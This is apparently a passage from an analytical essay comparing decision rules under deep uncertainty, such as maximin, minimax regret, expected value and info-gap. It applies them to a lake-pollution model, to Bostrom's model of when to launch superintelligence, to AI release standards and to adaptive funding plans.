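ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), an exercise for a university course, rebuilds the model. It doesn't reproduce every original result, but it shows roughly how much the strategies' results can differ. The lake's threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, and the town's best estimate is about 0.8. Strategy A, which is optimal if the town fully trusts its estimate, allows a fair amount of pollution from the start. Strategy G allows almost none at first and keeps a wide safety margin. A is better by 8 units of utility if the true threshold is 0.9, but G is better by 293 if it is 0.3, because under A the lake turns cloudy before the town has learned enough to stop.

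Maximin and minimax regret both pick G. So does a rule that allows a regret of up to 12, because G always stays within that limit and A exceeds it when the threshold is below 0.6. Expected value picks A only if the town is very sure of its estimate. If 0.3 and 0.9 were the only possible thresholds, the town would have to be more than 97% sure of 0.9. The disagreement here is about whether to trust a single estimate, since someone who maximises expected value but has 3% doubt would also pick G.

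*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) compares robust decision making (RDM) with info-gap on a climate problem. According to Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, a draft of the paper tested four strategies for cutting emissions against 2,662 combinations of uncertain values, using a model in which an important Atlantic current could collapse if carbon dioxide passed an unknown level. Hall and colleagues found that the two methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations", although the methods differ in the order of analysis and in how they treat gains, losses and imprecise probabilities.

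That is mildly reassuring, but with only four strategies, two methods could easily give similar answers. Sniedovich also complained that the draft didn't specify how each strategy's results were calculated, so nobody could check them. He asked why anyone would measure robustness outwards from one estimate when a computer could test every strategy in all 2,662 cases.

In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) explain why such rules agree in some problems and not in others. They break each rule into three steps. The planner decides what to measure, such as the payoff, the regret, or whether the result passes a threshold, then selects which scenarios to use, and finally combines the results into one score. Two rules tend to rank a pair of options the same way if the rules' steps are similar, or if one option is better than the other fairly consistently across the scenarios.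 Case studies of Adelaide's water supply, the management of Lake Como, and flood protection on an invented river based on the Rhine supported this.

In the example table, maximin and minimax regret differ only in the first step, but one selects the slowdown and the other selects the split. This can happen because neither option is better in every scenario.

McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the rule to the decision. A threshold rule suits a city that must not run out of water, a regret rule suits a city worried about building expensive reservoirs it won't need, and rules that emphasise extreme scenarios suit decisions where failure would be severe. This is sensible advice for water planners, but it is harder to follow for AI, where people worry about both catastrophe and wasted effort in the same decision.

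### Whether to slow down

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has analysed one such decision in terms of expected value. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch an AI far more capable than people, considering only the interests of those alive today. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that a launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

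(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. It doesn't follow that people should launch at once, because safety research may lower the risk while they wait. In his basic model, they should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is 19%. If research halves the risk every year, the best time is after about four years, when the risk is 3.4%. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, waiting reduces it too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, so the best choice in the model is to launch immediately.

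Bostrom adds many refinements, including aversion to risk and a preference for earlier benefits. In many versions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, because researchers learn most once they can study the actual system. He doesn't present this as a policy recommendation and lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving development to less scrupulous groups.

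The other rules give different answers to the same question. The table below uses his death rates and adds a simple choice between launching now, waiting ten years and never launching. The payoffs are average remaining years of life.

| Option | Safe now | Safe only after ten years | Never safe | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,099 |
| Wait ten years | 1,099 | 1,099 | 9 | 9 | 301 |
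| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,360 |

Under maximin, the best choice is never to launch, however small the risk, as long as it remains on the list of possibilities. Under minimax regret, the best choice is to wait. Under expected value, never launching is best only if the chance that a launch would be safe, either now or in ten years, is below about 3%. Otherwise, waiting is better than launching now if "safe only after ten years" is at least about 27% as likely as "safe now".

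Minimax regret favours waiting only because the table includes a scenario in which waiting makes the launch safe. If the planner removes that scenario, the largest regret is 40 for launching now, 301 for waiting and 1,360 for never launching. Under the rule, the planner should then launch immediately, even if they think launching is 99% likely to kill everyone. Few people would accept that conclusion, and a planner maximising expected value would reject it.

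The choice of whose lives count matters at least as much as the choice of rule. Suppose that if humanity survives, later generations live a total of 1,330 years for each person alive today, whether or not anyone launches superintelligence. That is only about 18 generations at today's population and life expectancy. Under expected value, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching then falls from 97% to about 50%. Minimax regret narrowly switches from waiting to never launching. Bostrom acknowledges this limit, citing his own earlier work showing that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they reduce the risk of extinction.

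Averaging years of life also hides how they are distributed. The model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Someone could reasonably accept the first option for their own life and still think the second would be a monstrous policy.

### Release standards and capability limits

AI companies face a smaller version of this choice each time they finish a model. A company could set a safety standard and release only models that meet it. It could also set capability limits and not go past each one until it had adequate safeguards. The company safety policies that Mengesha examined move in this direction by tying what a company does to the capability its models reach.

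Governments could by law allow advanced AI only once it has met safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that regulators could find it hard to define sensible criteria precisely enough.

Safety standards and capability limits resemble the minimum requirements of robust satisficing, since a model that fails isn't released, however useful it would be. But a company that uses them isn't necessarily satisficing, because other decision rules also produce thresholds. Bostrom's formula, for example, derives one from expected value. Unlike a satisficer's fixed standard, this threshold depends on how much waiting would reduce the risk. The acceptable risk is 19% when research removes a tenth of the risk each year, and 3.4% when research halves it. A maximin planner would set the threshold at zero, which no real system could meet.

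A company that refused to release any model it might lose control of would seem closer to maximin, since it would be letting one outcome outweigh everything else. A company maximising expected value might also refuse, if it thought losing control was bad enough and likely enough. The difference would show if the chance of losing control were one in a million, because the company following maximin would still refuse and the one maximising expected value might not.

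How well a standard works also depends on how accurately tests can measure the risk. In another of Bostrom's models, the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is and treats seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. The system undergoes a safety test each time research has cut the risk by a further 20%, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. But such tests seldom distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, so a company could not use them to enforce a limit of 15%, though they are better at identifying extremely dangerous systems.

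Another difficulty with capability limits is that they need a measure of capability that tracks danger. As with any satisficing threshold, companies could agree on a number and still disagree about whether passing it makes the world more dangerous.

The choice of rule may matter very little when deciding whether to delay a single model. A delay of a month or two means some lost revenue for the company and some inconvenience for its customers, so even a modest chance of serious harm could justify it. The rules diverge more when each further delay has large downsides, or when nobody can say what would end the delay.

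### Keeping options open

Some proposals would postpone the choice between speed and caution. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI without yet regulating it heavily. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, secure ways for governments to share information, definitions that regulators can update quickly, and the capacity to test models before release. They think this would hardly slow innovation and that the main cost would fall on taxpayers.

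They reject the precautionary principle partly because it gives little guidance about what to regulate when nobody knows what the risks are. Their alternative rests on five assumptions, including that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks and that competent institutions take a long time to build. They argue that if the stakes are comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution, almost any government action that improves the odds even slightly is worthwhile.

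That last step is an expected-value argument, but a planner using maximin or minimax regret could support most of the list too. A measure that imposes little burden adds little regret if it turns out to be unnecessary, and it may improve the worst case. This agreement depends on the burden staying small, and mandatory testing before release could become a considerable one. People who think AI will arrive very soon may also doubt that new institutions would be ready. Governments would still have to decide when to use their new powers, and planners using different rules would disagree about that.

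In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND's Jackson (2026) expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, because companies are adding unpredictable systems to infrastructure that is already complicated and tightly connected. As a different hedge, he proposes that countries and companies aim for the largest benefit from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. A country that is good at containing and recovering from accidents might eventually overtake one that developed advanced AI first.

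Suppose two countries each gain 100 a year from advanced AI, but the first loses 40 a year to accidents and the second only 30. If the second starts three years later, its total net gain catches up 21 years after the first began. Resilience therefore helps in a long competition, but it helps much less if a rival can turn a three-year lead into lasting dominance.

Jackson expects resilience to be useful across a wide range of futures, and more useful the worse the accidents are. But he deliberately focuses on futures between abundance and extinction. Backup power and trained emergency teams would help little if AI killed everyone, so a maximin planner whose list included extinction might see no difference between a resilient country and a fragile one. Planners using the other rules would have good reasons to pay for resilience.

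### A plan that changes as evidence comes in

So far in the example table, the planner chooses once and never changes course. Suppose the planner can also choose an adaptive plan, which starts with the split and moves money towards present systems or long-run institutions as it becomes clearer which will matter. Its payoffs, also invented, are 82, 17, 85 and 50. When alignment is hard, the adaptive plan scores only 2 points more than the split if AI comes early, because there is little time to learn, and 10 points more if AI comes late.

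The adaptive plan beats the split in every scenario, so no planner would still choose the split. It also has the highest expected value of any option under both forecasts, 66.4 under the short-leaning one and 67.1 under the long-leaning one, and the lowest maximum regret, 13.

| Rule | Choice from the original four | Choice with the adaptive plan added |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, short-leaning forecast | Push | Adaptive plan |
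| Expected value, long-leaning forecast | Build | Adaptive plan |
| Maximin | Slowdown | Slowdown |
| Hurwicz rule, α = 0.4 | Push | Adaptive plan |
| Minimax regret | Split | Adaptive plan |
| Counting payoffs of at least 30 | Slowdown | Slowdown |
| Counting payoffs of at least 50 | Build | Build and adaptive plan tie |
| Counting payoffs of at least 75 | Split | Adaptive plan, after a tie with the dominated split |
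| Info-gap, short-leaning estimate, r = 35 | Slowdown | Slowdown |
| Info-gap, short-leaning estimate, r = 45 | Split | Adaptive plan |
| Info-gap, short-leaning estimate, r = 55 | Push | Adaptive plan |

Before the planner could adapt, each of the four options was picked by at least one rule. Now the rules almost always pick either the adaptive plan or the slowdown. The Hurwicz rule, which never picked the split, picks the adaptive plan when alpha is between about 0.30 and 0.58. The summary of an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), lists choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact as a mistake people make. In this table, at least, a planner who minimised regret would lose nothing by doing so.

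Maximin still picks the slowdown because its worst payoff is 30, while the adaptive plan's is 17. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, found something similar with the lake problem. They compared fixed pollution schedules with rules that adjusted pollution to the state of the lake. Adjusting made the strategies more robust, but it did not reduce how much performance a planner gives up in a reference scenario to do better across the other scenarios.

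The value of an adaptive plan depends on whether the planner can carry it out. Suppose unclear evidence or internal politics might stop the planner from moving the money. The planner would then get the split's payoffs, minus perhaps 5 points for monitoring the evidence, which gives an expected value of 55.5 under both forecasts. Under the short-leaning forecast, the push again has the highest expected value if the chance of failing to adapt is above 40%. Under the long-leaning forecast, the build does if that chance is above only 22%. A foundation that has never closed a programme early should probably not assume that it will be able to do so next time.

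The value of evidence can also depend on the decision rule. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, used a climate model with an uncertain threshold and found that better information was more valuable to planners who wanted robust strategies. This makes sense because such planners spend resources guarding against possibilities that information might rule out. For AI, it suggests that the people most worried about the worst case should be especially willing to fund tests that could show whether it is a real possibility.

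### When the rules agree and when they diverge

The rules agree most clearly when one option dominates all the others. Every rule then rates that option best or tied for best, and the planner can break any tie in its favour. Such an option is rare in a real list of AI policies, but people often create one by improving a plan, as the adaptive plan improved on the split. Looking for a better option can therefore be more useful than arguing about rules.

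Diminishing returns also bring the rules closer to agreement, because they raise the expected value of mixed plans. In the original table, the split trails the best option by 1.5 points of expected value under one forecast and by 4 under the other. If diminishing returns added slightly more than 4 points to each of the split's payoffs, it would have the highest expected value under both forecasts, as well as the lowest maximum regret, though maximin would still pick the slowdown.

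Planners can agree more readily on a step that is easy to reverse, because they don't have to settle what happens later. In the climate study by Rennels and colleagues, the policy that minimizes the largest regret and the one that minimizes average regret are nearly identical until 2050 and differ only after that. People who disagree about AI in 2040 may still agree on what to fund in 2027. Delaying a model's release is easier to agree on than publishing its weights, because a company can release the model later but cannot recall weights that are already public.

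Irreversible outcomes that are serious but unlikely can lead the rules to different policies, because expected value weights those outcomes by their probability while maximin gives them full weight. The rules agree again if the stakes are high enough. If the slowdown's payoff when AI comes early and alignment is hard rose from 30 to more than 122, with nothing else changed, the slowdown would have the highest expected value under the short-leaning forecast, even with the adaptive plan available. Under the long-leaning forecast, the payoff would have to exceed 226. Above the threshold for a given forecast, a planner who trusts the probabilities and one who ignores them both choose the slowdown, so they disagree only when the stakes are serious but below that threshold.

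The rules also diverge when the choice of policy matters much more in one scenario than in the others. Suppose the push earned 190 instead of 90 when AI comes early and alignment is tractable. Every other option would then fall at least 108 points short in that scenario, so minimax regret would pick the push however unlikely the scenario was. Expected value would also pick the push under the short-leaning forecast, which gives the scenario a 50% chance. But if the chance were only 10%, and the other three scenarios kept their proportions from the long-leaning forecast, expected value would pick the build. Maximin would pick the slowdown in both cases. Disagreements about short timelines may often be like this, in which case better forecasts would help planners who use expected value but make no difference to those who use minimax regret or maximin.

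The last reason the rules diverge is that protecting against the worst case means doing worse in other scenarios. The slowdown beats the adaptive plan by 13 points when AI comes early and alignment is hard, but trails it by 27, 35 and 5 in the other three scenarios. If it trailed by only 3 in each, it would have the higher expected value under the short-leaning forecast, though still not under the long-leaning one. People who favour a slowdown can therefore win over some of their opponents by finding a version that loses less in those three scenarios, without first persuading them to use maximin.
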